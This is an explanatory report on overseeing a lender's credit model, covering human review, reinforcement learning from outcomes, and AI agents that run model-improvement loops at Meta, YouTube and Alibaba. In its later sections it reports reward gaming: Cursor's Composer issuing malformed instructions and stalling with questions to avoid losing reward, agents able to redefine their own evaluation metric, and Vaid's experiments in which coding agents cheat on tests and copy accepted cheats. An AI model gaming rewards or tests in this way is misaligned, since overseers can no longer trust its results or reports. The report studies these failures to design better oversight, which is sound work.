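At the lender, the reviewer could start with a description of what changed and why, and with 20 applicants who would get a different decision under the candidate model. Before opening the test results, the reviewer would write down whether those decisions make sense and what default rate to expect in each main segment, because seeing a row of passed tests first might keep them from asking questions. In the example of the hidden defaults, a reviewer who had written "about 4%" for salaried borrowers would see from the results that the candidate predicted 1%, and would have a reason to call the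 collections department.

The reviewer can still change the judgement after seeing the software's verdict, and the system should keep both versions. The lender can then check how often the reviewer did so and, once the loans come due, whether the changes improved the judgements.

### Measuring the catch rate

The bank knows which updates its reviewer blocked, but not how many harmful ones got through. It can estimate this by planting faults. Someone outside the review team takes an ordinary update, reverses the effect of one input or hides some defaults, and puts it in the review queue. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Software must prevent planted updates from going live, even if the reviewer approves them.

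The estimate will be rough. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The bank also has to count wrongly blocked updates, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every fault. It should mix the planted faults into the normal flow of work. A test in which half the updates are faulty would probably overstate the reviewer's usual catch rate, for the reason Wolfe and colleagues found. Twenty planted faults among 400 real updates would roughly double the share of harmful ones, which might help the reviewer stay alert.

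For the lender, with four releases a year, planted faults and old cases are almost the only practice its reviewers will get.

Planted faults test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to record, for each defect found later, who or what had reviewed it and how long it took to discover. The bank could also plant new kinds of fault based on every harmful update that reached customers.

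Fairness is harder to measure this way. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a reviewer relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right outcome, and people may disagree about what is fair. For those cases, the bank could have two people judge the same update separately and compare their reasons. If they often disagree, the bank may need to settle its policy before it can train anyone to apply it.

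### Time, authority and skill

If the bank's updates double to 800 a year while its reviewer still has 1,200 hours, each update gets an hour and a half, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The reviewer then catches 16 of 40 harmful updates instead of 12 of 20, so the monthly report shows an improvement even though the number of harmful updates that go live has tripled from eight to 24.

The bank therefore needs a limit on how many updates a person reviews in a week, and a rule for what happens to the rest. If updates pass automatically once the queue is full, developers have a reason to fill it. Updates over the limit should instead wait while the current model stays in use, unless that model is doing harm.

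A reviewer who blocks an update holds up somebody's project, and the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that many people in that position would side with the company. Bodkin and colleagues propose several protections for audits at AI companies that would also suit a bank: a block stays in force during an appeal, a separate board decides the appeal, and a named executive is responsible for fixing the problem. They would also forbid retaliation against the people under audit, and the bank should extend that protection to its reviewers. It could check for retaliation by comparing the pay and promotions of reviewers who often block updates with those of reviewers who rarely do.

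Reviewers also lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because its operators get out of practice. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster on average. A validator who only reads an agent's reports might lose skill in the same way.

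The lender could have its staff validate one of the four yearly releases by hand, without AI, and compare their findings with the software's. Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose an oral examination. Auditors choose a piece of work at short notice, and the people responsible must explain, without AI's help, what it does, why they built it that way and how it fails. If nobody can explain an important part, the release stops until somebody can. No company has tried this yet, so its cost and effect on quality are unknown. It would suit a small lender better than most statistical methods, because a single meeting can show that nobody understands a model.

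### Signs of rubber-stamping

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor review. If 5% of updates are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all updates. The reviewer in the example approves only 87.5% and looks stricter, but most of the extra refusals are mistakes. Other signs are more informative, though most of them also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
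|---|---|
| Approvals take less time than reading the report would | The reviewer knows the model well and little has changed |
| More approvals come without a comment | The updates or the tests have improved |
| The reviewer's final decision almost always matches the software's | The software is nearly always right |
| Approvals bunch together just before a deadline | The developers submit their work late |
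| The reviewer can't explain what changed | A colleague on the review can |
| Planted faults pass | The faults were too small to matter |

Bodkin and colleagues give a similar warning about figures such as comments per thousand lines. A fall in comments is a reason to investigate, but steady numbers don't show that reviewers understand what they approve. If the bank made comments a target, reviewers would probably write more of them without understanding the work any better.

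The bank should also examine the updates that reviewers block. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, people overrode the fairer system partly to suit their own preferences. A reviewer who often blocks updates that would approve more applicants from one group may be introducing a bias that the model doesn't have.

### Review as a way to assign blame

Some critics think human review serves mainly to provide someone to blame. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people can't do the oversight most of these policies require. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because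 the reviewer takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that this depends on how an organisation designs the review. In their scheme, a whole team is responsible for understanding its work, nobody has to explain what the field doesn't understand, and a failure leads to repairs rather than punishment. They also see some accountability as useful, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

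Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the human reviewers. The public would then review and approve the plan democratically. A private lender has no public vote, but it can apply the first half of the proposal by refusing to approve any change plan that relies on human review until somebody has measured what share of errors the reviewers catch.

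Measuring the catch rate also addresses much of the criticism about blame. A bank that doesn't know the rate can blame the reviewer after a disaster. But if a bank knows that its reviewer misses eight of 20 harmful updates and keeps the arrangement anyway, it has accepted those misses, and whoever approved the arrangement is responsible for them.

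## What reinforcement learning from outcomes would require

The lender's software has so far followed rules that people wrote, such as those for when to retrain and which candidate models to release. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and changes its own rule to get higher scores. The lender's credit model could learn from profits and losses which applicants to accept, or its governance process could learn when to retrain, repair or roll back a model. The credit model is the easier case, but even there the lender lacks most of what the method needs.

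### How learning from reward works

The state is the information the program has when it acts, such as an applicant's income and debts. An action is one of its options, here to approve or reject. The reward is the number it is trained to maximise. If the lender earns $440 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, the reward for approving is 440 or −5,000, and the reward for rejecting is zero. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions.

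With these rewards, a loan to someone whose chance of default is p earns 440 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p on average. This is positive when p is below about 8%, so the best policy, given everyone's true risk, would be to lend to everybody below that threshold and nobody else.

In reinforcement learning generally, an action can change the states that follow. For example, raising a borrower's credit limit today affects how much debt that person has next year. In the simpler bandit problem, decisions don't affect later states. Loan approval is close to a bandit problem because the lender decides on one applicant, sees the reward and moves on to the next.

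Scheduled retraining fits a model to the records that have accumulated. A reinforcement learner also influences which records will exist, because it gets results only for the actions it takes. It may therefore benefit from exploration, such as accepting a small expected loss on an approval because the result will improve later decisions.

Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* that ordinary lending already fits this description, except that it leaves out exploration. They call this policy "greedy" because it always picks the applicants who look best on current evidence. One alternative they tested is Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of estimates that fit the records, draws one at random each round and acts as if it were true.

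This could have helped the group in an unfamiliar occupation that the lender stopped lending to after four defaults in 40 loans, although the group's true default rate was 5%. If the lender knew nothing else about the group, about 23% of the draws for its default rate would fall below 8%. The group would still get some loans, and the new records would eventually correct the mistake.

In the simulations by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues, a lender chose 10 of 100 applicants each round, from four groups with different patterns of default. The exploring policies beat the greedy one when defaults followed the kind of model the policies assumed. When a more complex process generated the defaults, the policies' simple models limited their performance. Unlike any real lender, the simulated lender also saw every outcome before the next round.

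### Where live feedback works

This method is well suited to recommending things to read or buy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, describe recommendation as a bandit problem in which the user's profile is the state, the recommended item is the action, and a click or purchase is the reward. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues tested a bandit method on 33 million records from the news section of Yahoo's front page. It got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit method that ignored differences between readers. Showing someone a dull headline does little harm, and the website can record within minutes whether the person clicked.

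Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, updates its models from live feedback many times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

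Each update makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Calculating the update requires data from the current policy, so after every change Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

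Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy even with that much data.

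Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. It has to issue a correctly formatted instruction to edit a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with malformed instructions, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing malformed instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

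Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch in live use than in a simulation, because users who want to get something done will complain. But users can complain only about problems they notice. A programmer notices when an assistant keeps asking questions instead of writing code, but a rejected loan applicant doesn't know that a better model would have approved the loan.

### How the lender compares

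| Requirement | Cursor's coding models | The lender's credit model |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that captures the aim | Roughly: users keep edits they like | Partly: profit ignores harm to people wrongly rejected |
| Outcomes that arrive soon | Usually within an hour | After about 12 months |
| Permission to explore | A bad suggestion wastes a moment | A bad loan costs $5,000 and hurts the borrower |
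| Enough repetitions | Over 400 million requests a day for Tab | About 270 applications a day |
| Stable conditions | Little changes within a few hours | The economy can turn before results arrive |
| A way to test a new policy before use | Test suites, then a live comparison | Old records, which omit rejected applicants' outcomes |
| Hard limits | Users can refuse or undo most edits | Possible: separate software can block a loan |

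At 100,000 applications a year, the lender would need 4,000 years to receive as many requests as Tab handles in a day. It could learn something useful from far fewer, but it could not keep correcting its reward by trial and error as Cursor did, because each correction would take a year to show results.

The reward is also harder to define than it looks. Rejecting an applicant earns zero whether or not the person would have repaid, so wrongful rejections never lower the score. If the policy can choose between types of loan, it might learn to offer risky applicants a loan with no payments due in the first year, because that loan couldn't default within the 12 months that the reward covers. A Cursor engineer would spot a similar problem within days, but the lender might make 60,000 loans before anyone noticed.

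Two sensible rewards can rank the same policy first and last. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated a lender collecting overdue loans by text message, app message, phone or field visit, sometimes with a discount for paying. A policy of field visits came last when the score was the balance recovered within nine months, less the discount the lender had first offered. It came first when the score was the cash borrowers paid over the same nine months. Neither measure included the cost of the visits. A learning program would have optimised whichever measure it was given, and someone at the lender would have had to notice that the best policy depended on that choice.

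Medicine differs from coding in some of the same ways, though feedback is not always slower. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before meals, several times a day, and the effect on blood sugar shows within hours. A program would therefore get plenty of quick feedback, but an experimental dose that is too high can cause a coma or death. For many other treatments, the outcome that matters, such as survival after cancer, also takes years to appear.

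### Judging a new policy by old decisions

Because the lender cannot try out policies freely, it would like to estimate from existing records how a new one would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation. The standard method requires knowing how likely the old policy was to take each action.

Write π₀(a|x) for the probability that the old policy took action a for an applicant with characteristics x, and π(a|x) for the probability under the new policy. With n records, each with a reward r, the inverse-probability estimate of the new policy's average reward is

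(1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r.

The weights correct for how often the old policy took each action. Among applicants with characteristics x, the old policy took action a with probability π₀(a|x). Multiplying that by the weight π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) gives π(a|x), so on average each action counts as often as the new policy would take it.

For example, the old policy might have approved a random 10% of 1,000 similar applicants and earned an average of $60 on those 100 loans. The new policy would approve half of the 1,000, so each loan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is 100 × 5 × $60 / 1,000, or $30 per applicant, which is what approving half of them at $60 each would earn.

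If the old policy never approved anyone like this, π₀ is zero and there are no loans to weight. The only records are rejections, which earned nothing, so the estimate treats the missing loans as if they would have earned nothing too. A new policy that approved 5,000 such people a year at an average loss of $1,500 each would lose $7.5 million annually, but the estimate would show no loss. It would also miss any profit if these people were good borrowers.

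The lender's ordinary policy approves every applicant on one side of a cut-off and rejects the rest. Its records can therefore show what would happen under a stricter cut-off, but not under a looser one.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one −0.7. Untried actions are counted as zero, which is the highest possible reward. If the bad policy takes untried actions at least 60% of the time, a program that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward may choose it, even with unlimited records.

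They compare three remedies: forbidding actions that the old policy never took, filling in the missing rewards with predictions, and considering only policies that rarely take untried actions. Restricting the choice of policies worked particularly well in their experiments. But it keeps the lender close to what it already does, and the lender's main reason for learning is to find good borrowers among the people it rejects. *DOLCE* (2025) similarly notes that common fixes, such as trimming the data, usually change the population that the estimate describes.

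Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes with methods known as reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such attempt at a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The paper concludes that the bank's data cannot identify what the method is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeatedly retraining a model with such methods can raise its overall accuracy while it catches far fewer of the cases it is meant to find.

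The weights can also produce wrong estimates when the records omit something that influenced the decision. In some of the simulations by Prado and colleagues, hidden facts such as a borrower's difficulty paying affected both how the lender contacted the borrower and whether the borrower paid. Several estimation methods then agreed closely but all underestimated the field-visit policy by about a fifth. Estimates based only on decisions the simulation made at random avoided this error, but their uncertainty ranges were about three times as wide.

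### What exploration would cost

The lender could get the records it lacks by approving some applicants at random. If it approved a random 1% of the 40,000 applicants it rejects each year, it would make 400 extra loans. If 36% of those borrowers defaulted, the expected loss after interest from the others would be about $1,500 a loan, or $600,000 a year. This exploration would use up about 6% of the roughly $10 million the lender earns each year on its 60,000 ordinary loans. The last results from the first year's loans would arrive at the end of the second year, when expected losses would total about $1.2 million.

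For this money, the lender would learn the overall default rate among rejected applicants to within about five percentage points. It would learn much less about any particular group of them. If a new policy would approve 2,000 of the 40,000 rejected applicants, only about 20 of the 400 trial loans would go to people in that group. If one of those 20 defaulted, the group's true default rate could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to 25%, so the lender wouldn't know whether lending to them made money.

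*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes two ways to cut the cost. The lender can limit how far past the cut-off it explores and how often, adjusting both limits as it learns. It can also offer rejected applicants a smaller loan.

| Plan for 400 trial loans | Default rate | Expected loss per loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
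| Any rejected applicant | 36% | $1,500 | $600,000 |
| Only applicants just past the cut-off | 12% | $210 | $85,000 |
| Any rejected applicant, a tenth of the usual loan | 36% | $150 | $60,000 |

The lender learns less from the cheaper plans. Someone may repay $1,000 and still default on $10,000, and Yang and colleagues find that small loans correct a biased model more slowly than full ones. Exploring just past the cut-off will not quickly reach a group that the model has badly misjudged, but it needs to find far fewer good loans to pay for itself. A loan with a 5% default rate earns about $170, so the lender would need to find about 500 such loans to recover $85,000, compared with about 3,600 for the random plan. The lender could also stop exploring and keep lending to the people it had found.

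Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, tried something like this with a South African lender that suspected its branches were rejecting too many applicants. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they had rejected into 705 clearly bad risks, who stayed rejected, and 787 marginal ones. Software then told the officers to approve 325 of the marginal applicants, chosen at random with a higher chance for those with better credit scores.

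The officers, whose pay depended partly on repayments, approved only 53% of those 325. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the resulting loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the company's ordinary loans to new customers. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the extra loans made a profit, though less than ordinary ones. Six to twelve months later, the applicants the software had picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely than the others to have a job, although there was some evidence that they felt more stress.

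So exploration need not be a pure loss, and some of the people a lender rejects may be better off with a loan. But the company charged 200% annual interest, which covers many defaults, and its typical loan was $127 for four months. The hypothetical lender risks far more on each loan and waits three times as long for the result.

The experiment also shows how easily staff can undo randomisation. If the officers approved the most promising 53%, the repayment figures describe only those people, not marginal applicants in general. The hypothetical lender would have to record both the software's instruction and what the officer did. Otherwise hidden influences would distort its estimates, as they did for the methods in Prado and colleagues.

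Exploratory lending must be lawful as well as affordable. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which applies from 20 November 2026, lets a creditor make a consumer loan only if an assessment, carried out in the consumer's interest, indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The directive sets no minimum probability of repayment, but a lender would struggle to defend a loan made mainly to collect data if the borrower had a 36% risk of default. It could more easily defend a loan just past the cut-off, where 88% of borrowers would repay.

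Applicants assessed automatically can also ask for an explanation and a human review. If a reviewer overturns a decision, the lender should mark it as a human decision and leave it out of the random sample.

### Keeping a bad policy out of use

A common way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the learner may accept the penalty if the rest of the reward is large enough, or misjudge how often the harm will happen. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), put the limit on the learning algorithm instead. The user defines a measure g of unwanted behaviour, where a value above zero means too much of it, and a tolerated probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

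Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from it. For the lender, g could be the new policy's default rate minus the old one's. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may release a policy that raises the default rate at most 5% of the time.

The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to find a promising policy and the other to test whether that policy meets the limit with enough confidence. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place. The user can set several limits at once, so the lender could also limit the gap in approval rates between groups.

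Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it still found better policies with one to five months of data. The researchers say neither algorithm is ready for patients.

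Such a test would need a lot of loans. Say a sample of loans under a new policy has a default rate of 5%, and the lender wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5.5%. A standard t-test would need about 5,100 loans. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how losses are distributed, would need about 60,000, or a year's lending. If the lender used reweighted records of old decisions instead, the weights would usually add noise and increase the number of loans needed. The lender should therefore expect "no solution found" quite often.

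Other methods keep each update close to the old policy. Thomas and colleagues cite an algorithm by Laroche and others (2019) that changes a decision only where the records contain enough examples of the alternative and otherwise copies the old policy. If the lender required 100 comparable loans before making a change, this would protect it against bad updates. But it would also keep rejecting the kinds of applicants it had always rejected, because it has no repayment records for them, so it would still need a separate budget for exploration.

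An average can also hide rare, large losses. Two policies with the same average profit could differ greatly in their worst year, and a small lender might survive that year under only one of them. UMass' *AI Safety Research* page lists a 2021 paper from the same research programme on how to estimate, with stated confidence, how much a new policy's results would vary.

These guarantees cover only the harms someone thought to define, and they assume that future applicants resemble past ones. Some limits should therefore not depend on statistics. Separate software can block any loan above a fixed predicted risk and stop exploration after 400 loans or a set loss, whatever the learned policy recommends. The South African lender similarly excluded the 705 clearly bad risks.

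### A governance process that learns by trial

The other proposal is to let a program learn how to govern the model. Each month it might choose to keep the current version, recalibrate it, retrain it or restore an earlier one, which gives it 12 trials a year. If it distinguishes only three levels of drift and whether calibration is good or bad, there are six states with four possible actions in each, or 24 combinations. Trying each combination once would take two years, even if every state came up equally often.

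The program would have to try each action many times. The mildly stale model in the retraining example causes only three extra defaults a month, which are hard to distinguish from chance variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between retraining and waiting, the program would need about 410 months of each, or nearly 70 years in total. It could learn much faster about actions that change the default rate by a percentage point, but people would probably notice effects that large without its help.

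The trials also overlap. If the program retrains the model in March and recalibrates it in May, both changes affect the loans made in June, whose results arrive the following summer. Exploration would be a further difficulty. To measure the value of a rollback, the program would sometimes have to leave a version it had flagged as faulty in use, and someone would have to explain that decision to the applicants this version rejected.

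There is also no agreed reward. If the program were rewarded for a low recorded default rate, it could score well by releasing stricter and stricter versions. If each rollback lowered its score, it would learn to leave faulty models in place. If the reward included fairness, somebody would have to put a price on it, for example by deciding whether one more approval in a disadvantaged group is worth $1,400. The choice of reward can change the program's behaviour completely, as it did in the flight-delay experiment by Valli V and Ji.

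A bank that made one decision per model each month would make 1,200 decisions a year across 100 models, but lessons from a fraud model may not apply to a mortgage model. The bank could instead train the program on as many simulated histories as it wanted. The program would then learn the assumptions built into the simulation about how often conditions change and how much retraining helps.

A simpler way to handle retraining is to tune the schedule or trigger on old records. The lender can then see the result of every option, not just the one it chose at the time, so it doesn't need to explore. People can also inspect the resulting rule before it affects anyone.

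Reward learning is better suited to small governance tasks that come up often and get quick feedback. A large bank's monitors might raise 50 alerts a day, and a program could learn which to show first from whether staff found them useful. But if staff tended to dismiss alerts that took a long time to investigate, the program would learn to put those last, including some of the most important.

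## AI agents that run the improvement cycle

A program that learned to govern the lender's model purely by trial and error would need decades of results. An AI agent can draw on what engineers have written about machine learning and on records of past experiments, so it needs far fewer trials. Meta and YouTube already use agents to improve the models that choose which adverts and videos people see. The agents propose changes, train new versions and compare the results. The companies differ mainly in how often an agent needs a person's approval to continue.

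### Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent

In March 2026 Meta announced the Ranking Engineer Agent, which improves ads ranking models. These models predict how likely someone is to respond to an advert. The agent gets ideas from a database of past experiments and from a research program that studies the current model. An engineer works with the agent to turn the ideas into a plan. The agent estimates how much computing the plan needs, and the engineer approves it before anything runs.

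The agent then tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the budget on the best candidates. Training takes hours or days, so the agent shuts down after starting a job, and a background system restarts it when the job ends. If a job fails, the agent consults a list of common faults and changes the plan without asking anyone. But people give the final approval, and the agent can work only on the ads ranking code and has to pause or stop when it reaches the budget limit.

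According to Meta, three engineers used the agent to propose improvements to eight models. That would previously have taken 16 engineers, two per model, so output per engineer rose about fivefold. The figure counts proposals, and Meta doesn't report how many went live.

Meta also says the agent doubled average accuracy "over baseline approaches" across six models, but doesn't define accuracy or the baseline. A model that is right 60% of the time can't become twice as accurate, so Meta may mean that the agent's improvements were twice as large as those from earlier methods.

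### A checkpoint after every stage

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta system. Many of the same engineers worked on both systems, so the two reports aren't independent evidence.

A-MLE's agent reads the model's settings, its recent results and the list of techniques already tried, then proposes a few new techniques. A reviewer approves an idea or substitutes another. The agent plans the experiments, and the reviewer confirms the plan and the computing budget. The agent edits a copy of the code, tests it, trains the candidates and deals with failures. The reviewer then checks the results and statistics. After that, the agent writes a proposal, which the reviewer revises and sends through Meta's usual review. The agent also records how each technique performed, so that later sessions can try it on similar models.

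Gao and colleagues say this structure catches an invented code change before training starts. But the reviewers at their listed checkpoints see the plan before the agent writes the code and the results after it trains the model, so catching a bad edit in between depends mostly on automated checks. These checks do stop calls to functions that don't exist, one of the agent's recurring mistakes.

The agent also sometimes promoted a candidate after a single training run, even though results varied a lot between runs. A rule that automatically repeats such runs made this less common. At other times, the agent abandoned good candidates because a temporary computer fault looked like a model failure.

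On single-step questions about operating one experimental model, the agent scored 68% with Meta's own tools and knowledge, compared with 16% for a generic machine-learning agent and 8% for a plain language model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tools around a language model matter more than its general ability. Meta's agent also completed all four longer tasks, such as retraining a model on newer data and reporting the results.

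A-MLE's best search reduced the experimental model's prediction error by 2.56% on past data, compared with 0.44% for a search that tried a single idea. Gao and colleagues report no live test. They say that, compared with manual work, A-MLE completed several times as many rounds per engineer, more of its training runs succeeded, and reviewers accepted more of its proposals, but they withhold the figures. Reviewers praised the proposals' statistics and documentation, so some of the higher acceptance rate may reflect better writing rather than better models.

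### YouTube's two agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that needs much less approval. Its two agents share a journal of every version tried and its results.

The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score candidates on past data. It can change the model's training method, its network structure, or the reward, which defines what the model learns to predict. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates and chooses which to try on real users. It trains the chosen ones, assigns them traffic, collects the results and ends unpromising experiments.

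Engineers only need to supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end, so candidates reach users in experiments without a person approving each one. Wang and colleagues show only one kind of guardrail on the user metrics, which is an instruction in the online agent's prompt, such as not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%. They describe no separate software that would stop an experiment if the agent ignored the instruction.

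| Step | Ranking Engineer Agent | A-MLE | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Agent and engineer together | Agent proposes, a person approves or replaces | A person gives the starting idea, the agent develops it |
| Set the plan and computing budget | Agent proposes, an engineer approves | Agent proposes, a person approves | Agent |
| Train candidates and handle failures | Agent, within the budget | Agent, within the budget | Agent |
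| Judge results on past data | Agent | Agent, then a person checks | Agent |
| Start a live test | Not described | Not described | Agent |
| Release | People give final approval | Usual company review | People review the live results |

Wang and colleagues list nine agent-made changes that went live on YouTube. In one, the agent replaced the training algorithm, which raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% and a metric for the affected part of the site by 0.12%. The largest gain was 1.10%, on another part of the site. On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of engineers' launches over six months on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. The system ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand, and its language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months.

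YouTube's engineers measured all of these results themselves and don't name the metrics. They also don't say how many live tests they ran to get the nine launches, so chance may have inflated the published gains.

### When the agent can change the yardstick

YouTube's agent can compare versions by their loss, a measure of prediction error, when it changes the training algorithm or the network, because the definition of the loss stays the same. Changing the reward changes that definition, so the losses are no longer comparable. As Wang and colleagues explain, a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict.

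The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose a model gives every applicant the average 12-month default risk of 5%. Its average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. An agent then changes the target to default within six months, which covers only a third of those defaults. A model that gives every applicant the new average risk of 1.7% has an error of about 0.016. The error has fallen by about two-thirds, although the model still doesn't distinguish between applicants.

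If the evaluation is fixed, people can set the release criteria once and let the agent search for improvements. Methods such as REUSE can then limit how many false improvements pass, however long the search runs. If the agent can change the evaluation, that limit gives little assurance, because the agent can get a candidate through by making the evaluation easier.

YouTube deals with this by judging the reward against outside measures. The agent scores a new reward on past data, for example by checking how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. The online agent then checks candidates against live metrics that represent the company's goals, which it has no authority to redefine.

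This works only as well as the live metrics do. A reward that kept people watching videos they later regretted could pass both tests if the live metrics also favoured time spent on the site. The agent can use survey responses in a reward, but outsiders can't tell whether the live metrics include them.

In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents change a model's training goal, or loss function, but not the measure used to evaluate the model. Their system, from the online retailer Alibaba, recommends products and is intended for "human-free operation". During 50 rounds, one change to the loss function improved recall by 1.18% and another reduced it by 0.82%. Recall measures how often an item the user chose appears among the model's top suggestions. The agents could recognise the second change as a mistake because they judged every round by the same measure.

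In the developers' seven-day live test, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%. A week is too short to show whether users would tire of the new recommendations.

An agent that tunes a model against a fixed metric needs a budget, a reliable test for accepting changes, and occasional checks of its results. If the agent can also change the metric, a person must approve the new definition before anyone looks at the scores, because a good score on a poorly defined metric is misleading. The company should keep reporting the old metric beside the new one, and keep some users on the old version until it knows the outcome it cares about.

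That might take YouTube weeks. In one case, its agents tuned four numbers in the reward using only live results. They found a better setting in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months and failed. The lender would need at least a year for each attempt.

The agent's access matters as much as its instructions, so the lender should keep the test loans and the scoring code where the agent can't change them. Otherwise, an agent that prepares the data could drop every loan with a missing field from the test set. If most of those borrowers were self-employed and hard to predict, the candidate model's ranking would seem to improve.

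### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also cheat on an evaluation it isn't allowed to change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether such cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, an automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so it rejected honest programs and accepted ones that cheated.

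The table shows results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
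| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid reports no comparison group for that experiment, so it's hard to say how much of this cheating came from seeing the rejected cheat. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any cheat, after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The audit result is clearer because the two groups saw the same record except for one line, and that line reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

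Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may take the acceptance as permission, and they often gave it as their reason. The cheat also shows them a method that works. If the cheat is rejected, agents no longer have that permission, but they can still see the method.

This matters for all the systems described above, because their agents learn from records of earlier experiments. Mu and colleagues keep failed attempts in the record as warnings, and when they removed the record, recall fell by 3.5%. A company that deleted its failed attempts would therefore lose useful warnings. It could instead delete only the code for a cheat and keep a written explanation of why someone rejected it, but nobody has tested whether that stops agents from copying the cheat.

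Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each task in a new session might therefore reduce this carryover.

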